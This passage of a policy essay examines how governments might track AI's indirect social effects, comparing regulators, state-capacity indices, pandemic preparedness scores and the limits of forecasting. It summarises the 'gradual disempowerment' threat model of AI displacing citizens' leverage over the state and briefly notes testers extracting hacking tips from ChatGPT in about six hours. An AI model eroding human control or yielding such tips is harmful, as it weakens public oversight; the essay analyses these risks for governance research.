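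Their brief also gives an example of how reducing a model's harmful output can harm people elsewhere. To make one of its language models produce less abusive text, OpenAI needed labelled examples of abuse to train a filter. It hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence all day. A test of the model's output would have recorded the improvement but not the harm to these workers. Chen and Metcalf conclude that developers and regulators should answer for both a system's performance and its effects on society, including on who holds power over whom.

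They draw on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), in which Andrew Selbst and colleagues trace such mistakes to abstraction, the programmer's habit of treating a component as a black box. They describe five traps:

- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system that decides the outcome. A fair score for a defendant's risk of reoffending doesn't make sentencing fair if judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others.
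- **Portability:** moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail.
- **Formalism:** reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula.
- **Ripple effects:** missing how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- **Solutionism:** overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology.

Of these, ripple effects are the closest to the report's higher-order effects. Framing is the more basic error, because nobody will look for ripple effects in a part of the system they have left out.

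Some people who work on AI safety make a similar complaint about their own field. A model that reliably does what its users intend will also help a user who wants to build something dangerous. Techniques that make models obedient also help companies ship products sooner. Whether such research makes people safer therefore depends on who uses it and what they want, so researchers need to understand society as well as the AI. It is plausible that obedience still helps on balance, because AI that ignores its instructions may be the greater danger, but this also depends on a guess about who the users will be.

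These cases show that adaptation can decide whether a technology helps or harms, but not that it produces the largest effects. Nobody has a common unit for comparing road deaths with the spread of the suburbs. The worst effect of nuclear weapons would be direct. An epidemic started with a model's help would also be a direct effect, and testing a model's capabilities before release is a sensible way to guard against it.

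When a technology has many uses, adaptation often produces effects big enough that a government needs to know about them. This weaker premise is easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument.

Some AI scenarios leave out adaptation, as regulators do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. In the two scenarios Jedlička examines most closely, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and hardly anyone strikes or revolts. Jedlička expects organised resistance, and uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they *expect* extremely advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. Similarly, in a bank run, a sound bank fails because customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

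English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12 and farm workers did so in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. These examples suggest that protest is likely, but they provide less evidence about whether it would change the outcome. The paper gives no probabilities.

Expectations matter more for governance. Students may avoid a profession because they think AI will take it over, years before any firm in it has bought AI software. A regulator that waits for a product to reach the market would then record the product's arrival rather than the expectation that changed the students' choices.

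### Who follows the effects across sectors

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is technology law's closest counterexample. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess their systemic risks every year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law groups these risks into four categories: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their algorithms contribute to these risks.

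The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with enough users to assess how they affect those users. This is close to the reverse of the AI Act, although both laws use the phrase "systemic risk". Outside auditors check the platforms' work, and researchers can apply for data. But each platform writes its own assessment and knows mainly about its own service, while a teenager's sleep may depend on three apps, a school and a family. EU authorities must also publish a yearly report on the main risks across platforms, which fills some of that gap, but only for platforms.

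Environmental law has required more foresight. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study significant environmental effects before they build, fund or permit a major project. From 1978, the regulations under it expressly included growth that a project would encourage and changes in land use and population density, much like the effects highways had on cities. But agencies mostly had to predict effects and seldom had to check their predictions afterward. In 2025, the government withdrew those regulations, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how far to trace indirect effects. A company usually needs no federal permit to release an AI model, so the release does not trigger such a study.

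Central banks are a stronger counterexample. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound. A bank that sells assets to protect itself may look prudent, but if fifty do so in the same week, prices fall and all fifty are weaker. After the crisis, many governments gave their central banks or new committees the job of watching the financial system as a whole, with data from the banks and, in many countries, powers to make them hold more capital. This moved supervision from individual firms to how firms react to one another, which is what critics want for AI. Central banks had advantages, though. Money is easy to add up, banks already had to report to them, and the crisis had just shown everyone the harm that came from not watching the whole system.

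Public health surveillance starts from the harm, so it can pick up causes that nobody has listed. In 2019, American doctors and health departments noticed otherwise healthy young people in hospital with severe lung injuries. Investigators linked the outbreak to vaping, and in particular to an additive in some cannabis products. Doctors could notice the outbreak without anyone having to predict the additive, partly because the injuries were severe and appeared quickly.

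Legislatures have created bodies to follow effects through a whole system for money and disease, so the claim that no body can do this is false of government in general. The evidence for the claim is much stronger for AI. None of the three federal proposals, as their backers and reporters describe them, would give the new regulator that job. In the EU, the drafters of the code complained in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the Commission's AI Office even to scan the frontier of AI development, because staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. They wanted a foresight unit, and 100 people in the AI safety unit. The foresight unit would have followed what AI developers were doing, and only indirectly how schools or employers were responding.

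Other bodies do parts of the job. Statistics offices survey the whole economy, but their task is to measure change, not to explain which technology caused it. Parliaments' technology assessment offices can study causes but can rarely act on them. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers many sectors and relies on evidence that others collect. None of the AI laws above provides both the mandate and the means for the whole job, though some country may have done so.

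Even then, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because governance could have a working account of society spread across several ministries, as long as somebody could put the pieces together when needed. This arrangement may be enough for an effect within one sector. A health ministry, for example, can find out how diagnostic software is affecting hospitals without help from the ministry of transport.

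The loss of law trainees is a harder case. A labour ministry would see fewer junior openings and might blame a slump in property sales. An education ministry would see fewer applications to law schools and might blame fees. The AI regulator would see a model that had passed its tests. Ten years later, the courts would be short of experienced advocates. Each explanation is reasonable given that body's own figures. Testing the explanations against one another would require someone with access to all the figures and a reason to compare them.

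The charge that governments treat society as a black box is therefore strongest for slow effects of AI that cross several ministries, and much weaker for accidents and for harms that a single agency already tracks. A finance ministry might be able to track the cross-ministry effects, since it already asks other ministries for figures every year, but it would need a standing instruction to look for them and staff who understand the technology.

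## Institutional capacity: knowing, deciding and acting

A finance ministry instructed to look for AI's slow effects would have to find out, for example, that firms were hiring fewer trainees and why. It would then have to choose a response and get employers, schools and other ministries to change what they do. Institutional capacity consists of these three abilities, to know, to decide and to act, and an institution that lacks any one of them can fail.

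Congress and the states were able to agree on the American interstates and build them, but they knew too little about how the roads were changing the central cities, because official population totals hid the effects.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States had plenty of laboratories, hospitals and written plans, but it struggled to choose a policy for the country as a whole. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* how the states adopted different control strategies and the public got mixed messages.

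Maricopa County, Arizona, came close to failing at the third ability, acting. Its election officials knew what the law required and had nothing to decide, but after the 2020 election, coordinated activists filed so many public records requests that the county had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe this in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft.

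### Authority, will and speed

An institution can have the legal authority to act without being able to use it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use that power, it needs people who can show what the model does. Britain's AI Security Institute has such people, but it can't order a company to fix anything. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

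Political will is a separate matter. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the federal AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were right, the centre could still test models, but its superiors didn't want the public to see the results.

Speed is harder to separate from capacity. The British institute released its findings on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public as too dangerous, six days after the company announced it. An agency that took two years to do the same work would have the same technical ability, but its findings would come too late to be useful. But a government can also act quickly out of ignorance, for example by banning a product that nobody in the ministry has tried.

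### Measuring state capacity

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure how capable whole states are. Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic power, which covers what rulers can order without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, which is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A medieval king could have a subject executed on a whim, which the government of a modern democracy cannot do. But he had no means of finding out what most of his subjects earned, whereas a modern democracy deducts tax from nearly everyone's wages.

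Francis Fukuyama, in *What Is Governance?* (2013), compared four ways to judge a government:

- its procedures, such as hiring officials on merit
- its resources, such as tax revenue and the education of its officials
- its results, such as literacy
- its officials' autonomy, meaning their freedom from detailed political orders

Fukuyama distrusted results as a measure of government quality, because pupils' test scores, for example, depend on their families as well as on the education ministry. He preferred to look at capacity and autonomy together. Officials with too little autonomy follow rules that no longer make sense, while those with too much are accountable to no one. A more capable agency can safely have more autonomy. Ordering a testing centre to stop publishing its test results would reduce its autonomy without changing its staff or budget.

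The most widely used index of state capacity is probably Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman's, from *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021). They distinguish three dimensions of capacity: raising revenue, using force and administering. Their index draws on 21 indicators for 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue, police numbers and how often a country holds a census. It estimates the hidden quantity that best explains why these indicators tend to rise and fall together.

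Researchers built such measures to study civil wars and economic growth, and the measures are reasonable for that purpose. They reveal much less about a state's capacity to govern new technology. A single national score can't show that a state with excellent tax collectors has nobody who can test an AI model. Regular censuses are good evidence that a state can count things that change slowly and fit on a form, but not that it can track how the hiring of trainees has changed since last spring. The index also doesn't measure how quickly an agency can learn an unfamiliar subject, which may be the most important ability for governing a new technology.

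### Testing a capacity index against a pandemic

An index designed for one kind of threat should do better than a general one. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months, making it possible to compare the scores with how countries actually performed.

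Both countries did badly. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* puts American excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) at 932,000 for 2020 and 2021, and lists the UK among the twenty countries with the highest totals. Larger countries tend to have higher totals, so these figures alone prove little, but death rates did not support the index either. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths.

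According to later studies, the early comparisons were unfair to prepared countries in two ways. Countries with good laboratories and death registers record deaths that poorer countries miss, and the undercount is sometimes a factor of 50 or more. Rich countries, which tend to score well on preparedness, also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted first for unrecorded deaths and then for age, holding income constant. Three hundred days into each country's epidemic, a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths before these adjustments, and about 7 per cent fewer deaths after adjusting for unrecorded ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero. After the further adjustment for age, the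 same difference in score was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, with a margin of error from zero to almost 20 per cent.

The correlation between Global Health Security Index scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the larger EU countries and the UK it was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed much of these countries' apparently worse performance to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

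Ledesma and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 183 countries. For each one they calculated a ratio:

Excess deaths ÷ the deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for that age

A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as American death rates would imply for a population with its age structure. Adjusting for age changed the correlation between the index and excess mortality from +0.11 to −0.39. With income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted world average ratio was 1.79.

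That result is respectable but fragile. It relies on one institute's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back the original bias. That may well be the reason, but every estimate depends on a model where deaths went unregistered. The income-adjusted result also narrowly misses the strict threshold for statistical significance that the study set because it ran 57 tests. According to the GHS Index website's account of the study, some of its authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

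The "risk environment", a group of measures of how well a country is governed in general, held up better than the rest of the index, with a correlation of −0.59. It was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, compared with only −0.25 for the score for detecting epidemics. The United States ranked 30th of 57 high-income countries on the risk environment and had only the 41st-lowest death ratio among them. The reply therefore supports using the index as a rough guide to countries worldwide, but not its ranking of the United States first.

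The index also gave little weight to the ability to close borders, which mattered a great deal. Some islands did well by closing theirs and keeping the virus out. According to PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, higher scores predicted lower mortality in places that are not islands but had no meaningful relationship with mortality on islands. Anyone who designs a similar score for AI will have to guess which abilities will matter, probably with less experience to go on than epidemiologists had.

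### What the AI bodies could do in 2026

No comparable index has faced such a test for AI, but the main public bodies can be compared directly. The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute pays most staff up to £145,000, which is high for a civil servant, but some of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. A government can probably staff one institute by relying on people's sense of duty, but perhaps could not staff ten that way.

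The institute's main weakness is that companies choose what it sees. The New York Times reported that the institute gets early access to models but no information about how the leading ones were trained.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has at most a fifth of the British institute's funding. The New York Times put CAISI's funding for the year at about $10 million, while IFP, a think tank that wants it to have more, gave an operating budget of $15 million. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). But the agreements are voluntary and no statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration that lost interest could let the work lapse without asking Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that more money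 alone might not give CAISI the authority it needs.

The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that included people working on research funding and industrial policy.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so other governments depend on systems they could not build or inspect.

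In Britain, at least, the testers' knowledge does reach decision-makers. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles, including independent checks on developers, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). However, principles do not bind companies, and the largest developers are American.

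All three bodies mainly study models. The British institute does some work on society, including a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and it lists "societal resilience" among its research areas. But it is best known for results such as how long its testers took to get hacking tips out of ChatGPT (about six hours). A minister can't use that kind of expertise to find out whether law firms will keep hiring trainees.

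The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes a similar gap. It argues that a few well-informed analysts could have foreseen AI's rising demand for electricity years ahead, but that the federal government had neither the staff nor the mandate to look. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the same analysts would have made other forecasts that failed. Still, employing a small team costs very little compared with building a power station too late.

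### The danger of acting on a simplified map

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the classic warning against assuming that greater capacity is desirable. Scott writes about legibility, the degree to which a state can see and record the society it governs. States increase legibility through simplifications such as standard surnames, land registers and street grids. Problems arise when officials remake society to match the simplified record.

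From the late eighteenth century, German foresters who wanted timber they could count cleared mixed forests and planted a single species, often spruce, in straight rows. The first generation of trees did very well, but later ones grew worse because the foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, fungi and insects that kept the soil fertile. In Tanzania in the 1970s, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages where it could provide services and supervise farming. Many ended up on land they didn't know how to farm, and harvests suffered.

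Scott thought that the worst disasters needed four things together:

- a state that simplifies nature and society so that it can administer them
- planners with great confidence that science can redesign social life
- a government willing and able to force the plan through
- a society too weak to resist

The usual reply is that every modern state meets the first condition, and that it does a lot of good. Scott accepted much of this, since officials running a welfare system or a vaccination campaign also need to know who people are and where they live. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) measured legibility by how accurately censuses record ages. Where records are poor, suspiciously many people are listed as 30, 40 or 50. States with more legible societies tended to raise more tax. On this view, states with bad maps of society need better ones, along with courts, elections and newspapers that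 can stop officials from acting on the bad ones.

For AI policy, that reply is good but incomplete. A milder version of the problem can arise without a dictator. Congress used ordinary legislation to impose the visit-tracking app that reduced American home health aides' work to times and places. An official dashboard that scored each occupation's "exposure to AI" could do similar damage if colleges closed courses because of it. Officials would at least need to ask people in those occupations what the score leaves out. The reply also assumes that citizens will keep the power to object.

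### How AI might weaken its governors

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues address this worry. Following Easton and Deutsch, they describe institutions as processing information in three stages. Citizens send in votes, complaints and evidence; officials turn these into decisions; and the decisions go back to the public in a form people can understand and contest. AI could damage each stage even if every model did exactly what its users asked. The table lists the seven threats they identify, and the last column gives their view of whether better-behaved models would help.

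| Threat | What goes wrong | Would better-behaved models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People think and write with a few similar models, so fewer ways of seeing a problem reach public debate | Partly; present training methods help cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and flatter their users harden existing opinions | Partly, for the same reason |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible comments and appeals exceed what staff can read | No |
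| Epistemic flood | Producing plausible content costs far less than checking it | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why a system decided as it did in millions of cases | Yes, with explanations; no, with volume and trade secrecy |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models with the developer's values built in | No; it happens when the model works as designed |
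| Power concentration | Institutions come to need citizens less and AI suppliers more | No |

The first four threats mostly damage an institution's ability to know. Agencies have long taken a well-argued letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to spend an evening writing it. If a chatbot can write one in seconds, even a sincere letter may mislead officials about how much the sender cared. In January 2024, phone calls imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The calls were cheap to make, and tracing them required investigators in several states.

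That case shows the imbalance in effort but doesn't show that institutions will be overwhelmed, because they have AI too. A model can reduce 50,000 comments on a proposed rule to the dozen arguments they contain, which are what the agency needs because such a consultation isn't a vote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that the sorting system's mistakes would then determine who gets heard. This is a fair objection, though tired officials also make mistakes. Records requests like those in Maricopa County are a harder problem, because staff may have to search for and review documents for each one. Charging fees or requiring complicated forms would deter ordinary citizens more than organised groups. The draft suggests using panels of randomly chosen citizens, which nobody can flood, and platforms where people vote on short statements instead of submitting essays.

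The last threat in the table is more fundamental because it concerns why institutions respond to citizens at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. People influence the state explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because it needs them. It needs their taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs them to serve as soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, and it needs most of them to obey the law without being forced.

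Suppose AI does most of the work. The state then gets its revenue from taxing AI companies' profits, and machines do more of the policing and administration. Elections continue, but the government faces weaker consequences for neglecting voters than it used to. Nobody has to plan any of this. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind one another. Attempts to resist in one area run into pressure from another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against limits. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

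Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to look good at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenue. Its score on a capacity index would therefore rise. In Mann's terms, the state would gain infrastructural power while citizens lost the means of checking its despotic power.

Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income and so depends little on taxpayers. Many such countries are undemocratic, but the cause is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that already strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, police and soldiers, and the argument about AI is that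 all of these needs would shrink together, which no country has yet experienced.

People might strike or revolt first, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with good enough AI surveillance could break up a protest before it grew. A strike is also a weaker threat when the employer can replace the strikers. Resistance would therefore work best early, while the state and employers still need people. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages, which governments already publish, is a rough sign of how much the state needs them.

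## How far the social effects of technology can be predicted

Suppose a finance ministry had the staff, the figures and the instruction to follow AI's effects on law trainees. It might want to know several things in advance:

- whether a particular trainee will have a job in three years (an individual outcome)
- how many trainees firms will hire next year (a trend)
- how many more they would hire if the government paid part of the wage (the effect of an intervention)
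- when firms will stop training people as they do now (a structural break, after which the old relation between legal work and hiring no longer holds)

Predicting individual outcomes, overall trends and the effects of a policy are different tasks, and being good at one does not make a forecaster good at the others. Insurers can predict roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing which, and an accurate forecast of trainee hiring doesn't show whether a subsidy would raise it. Experts did badly in large tests of predictions about individuals and about trends.

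### Individual lives

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked research teams to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or joined job training. The data came from a sociological study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000 and interviewed their parents, their teachers and eventually the children. The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also saw the real outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many using machine learning.

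The organisers scored each entry like this:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the team's predictions ÷ squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect entry scores 1, and one no more accurate than predicting the average outcome for every child scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child. A simple model with four variables (the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a related measure at age nine) did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others.

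*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes are rare. Only 6 per cent of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had been evicted. A prediction that no family would be evicted would have been right for 94 per cent of them, but it would not have helped a housing office identify the families at risk.

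To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the error into two parts:

Expected squared error = variance of outcomes among people with identical records + squared error in estimating that group's average

The case of a boy they call Charles illustrates the first part of the error. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he got 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Records that ended at age nine could not have included any of this. Data on more families would reduce only the second part of the error. More variables per family would reduce the first part but make the second harder to reduce. This is because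 12,942 yes-or-no variables already allow more combinations than the number of people who have ever lived.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack important variables. There were examples of both in the interviews. Charles's basement was mostly luck, but a girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. A survey could have covered that kind of help.

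None of the six outcomes was an effect of technology, and other outcomes may be easier to predict. Still, a labour ministry shouldn't expect to predict which workers AI will displace, and a retraining scheme that relied on such predictions would probably spend much of its money on the wrong people.

It is much easier to estimate an average than to predict what will happen to one person. If 21 per cent of carers were laid off this year, a random sample of 10,000 would give that rate to within about a percentage point, even if nobody could say who would be laid off next. But the estimate would apply only to this year, and next year's rate may be different.

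### Trends over a year

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked social scientists to forecast 12 monthly American series, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In spring 2020, 86 teams received just over three years of past figures and forecast the 12 months from May. The study compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public, who saw the same figures, and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (the latest figure plus changes like those seen before) and a straight line through past data.

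The scientists' forecasts were more accurate than all three methods in one of the 12 series, which measured openly stated bias about women and careers. They were more accurate than the public's in four series but no better overall. In a second round that autumn, 120 teams forecast the next six months and beat all three methods in five series. On polarisation, however, the straight-line forecast had only about half the scientists' error.

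About half the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. Teams that used past data did better, simple models did better than complicated ones, and having published on the subject helped a little. The teams' confidence had no relation to their accuracy.

The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, which made forecasting harder but also happened to test how well the teams could forecast through a structural break. Many series jumped and then began to drift back, so the first six months were harder to forecast than the last six. Teams that forecast the same winter twice, in May and again in the autumn, cut their error by about a fifth the second time. This was probably because they had six months of pandemic data, rather than because the winter was closer, since distant months had been easier to forecast in the first round.

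The result covers only one year of American attitudes, so it may not hold for decades of adaptation to a technology, and the bias figures came from volunteers on a website. But it suggests a simple precaution. Whenever an expert tells a ministry how AI will affect hiring next year, the ministry can record a straight-line projection of past hiring alongside the forecast and later check which was more accurate. It shouldn't trust the projection too much, because a straight line will miss a sudden collapse in hiring.

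### AI forecasters in 2026

AI has since become very good at forecasting. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and machines that an AI had never won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). A month earlier, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgement from the previous year that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support the same conclusion.

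Metaculus, the platform behind the cup, also sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead this summer by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had won by 20 points.

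On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. Matching the superforecasters on those questions may therefore require little more than copying the market price.

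These contests mostly use short questions whose answers anyone can check. In its spring contest, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A forecaster can start from a recent figure, and somebody will publish the answer within months. After 99 such questions in a season, forecasters have a fair idea whether events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Someone who forecasts how AI will have changed the legal profession by 2040 must wait until then for a single result, and people will disagree about what it is.

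Small disagreements also grow over time. If one expert expects trainee hiring to rise by 2 per cent a year and another expects 4 per cent, their forecasts differ by about half a per cent after three months and by a third after fifteen years. Metaculus reminds its own bots in a prompt that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a three-month question but not for foreseeing a structural break.

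Forecasters have predicted progress in AI itself poorly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, and some experts see no anomaly, but Alexander argues that forecasters underestimate AI every year. Forecasts of AI's social effects depend on forecasts of its capabilities, so they include these errors as well as new ones about deployment and adaptation.

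### What a policy would change

Officials mostly want to know what would happen if they acted. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening is little help to an official who can't tell whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is if officials take a particular action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, and a new test is under way.

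Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about the effect of intervening. Suppose law firms that buy AI later hire fewer trainees. The software may be doing the trainees' work, or losing clients may be leading firms both to buy software and to cut recruitment. The forecast "if a firm buys AI, it will hire fewer trainees" is right either way, but discouraging the purchase would save jobs only if the software is replacing trainees.

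A trial can separate the two, and a well-designed trial can also detect some adaptation. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French scheme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. They randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in 235 areas, from none to all. Those who got help found stable jobs more often than their neighbours who didn't, but partly by taking jobs that the neighbours would otherwise have got. A trial that compared people only within one town would have counted those jobs as a gain.

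A ministry could test a trainee subsidy in the same way, but not the arrival of AI, because a model released in one town is available in all of them. A single employer can still introduce an AI tool one office at a time.

### Simulated societies

Researchers often use simulations to study what they cannot test directly. In an agent-based model, a programmer writes rules for thousands of imaginary people or firms and lets them interact. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, credit such models with showing that financial bubbles can arise from traders' interactions without a matching outside shock. They also warn that many different settings can reproduce the same facts, so a model that fits the data may still have the wrong rules.

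Language models can replace hand-written rules. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, which can range from a line about age, job and politics to a full interview transcript. The researcher then gives the model a question or situation, records the response, and repeats this for thousands of descriptions. In more elaborate versions, software stores what each character has seen and done, adds the relevant memories to the next prompt, and passes messages between characters.

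The early checks were encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to about 69 per cent of questions from a standard social survey. When the people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated 81 per cent of their answers, so the simulations were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people were. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and it did as well on unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. However, it tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

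Two tests from 2025 had less favourable results. Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and on "digital twins" built from detailed data about the same people. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but so were generic characters based on demographics alone, and the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low because most people give similar answers to most questions. A twin that always answers like the average American will usually be close, but it won't help identify the people who answer differently.

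In the other test, SimBench, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues checked how well models could reproduce the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets. The best model scored about 41 out of 100, where 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely. Newer models would probably score higher. The training that teaches models to follow instructions is a greater concern, because it improved their results on questions where people agree and worsened them where people are divided. New technologies tend to spread first among unusual people, so a simulation with too few of them could mispredict how a social change begins.

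Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they know what that decision caused. This is a good test of whether an AI can tell causes from coincidences, at least in a world with fixed rules.

None of these checks covers years of adaptation to a new technology. Researchers could run such a check on a past case by training a model only on text written before 1920 and having it simulate households that have just bought a car. There may be too little text from ordinary households for this to work.

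### When people react to the forecast

People also change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction about them, which Kertész and colleagues count among the main difficulties in applying the methods of physics to society. As an argument against governing by forecast, it has four premises:

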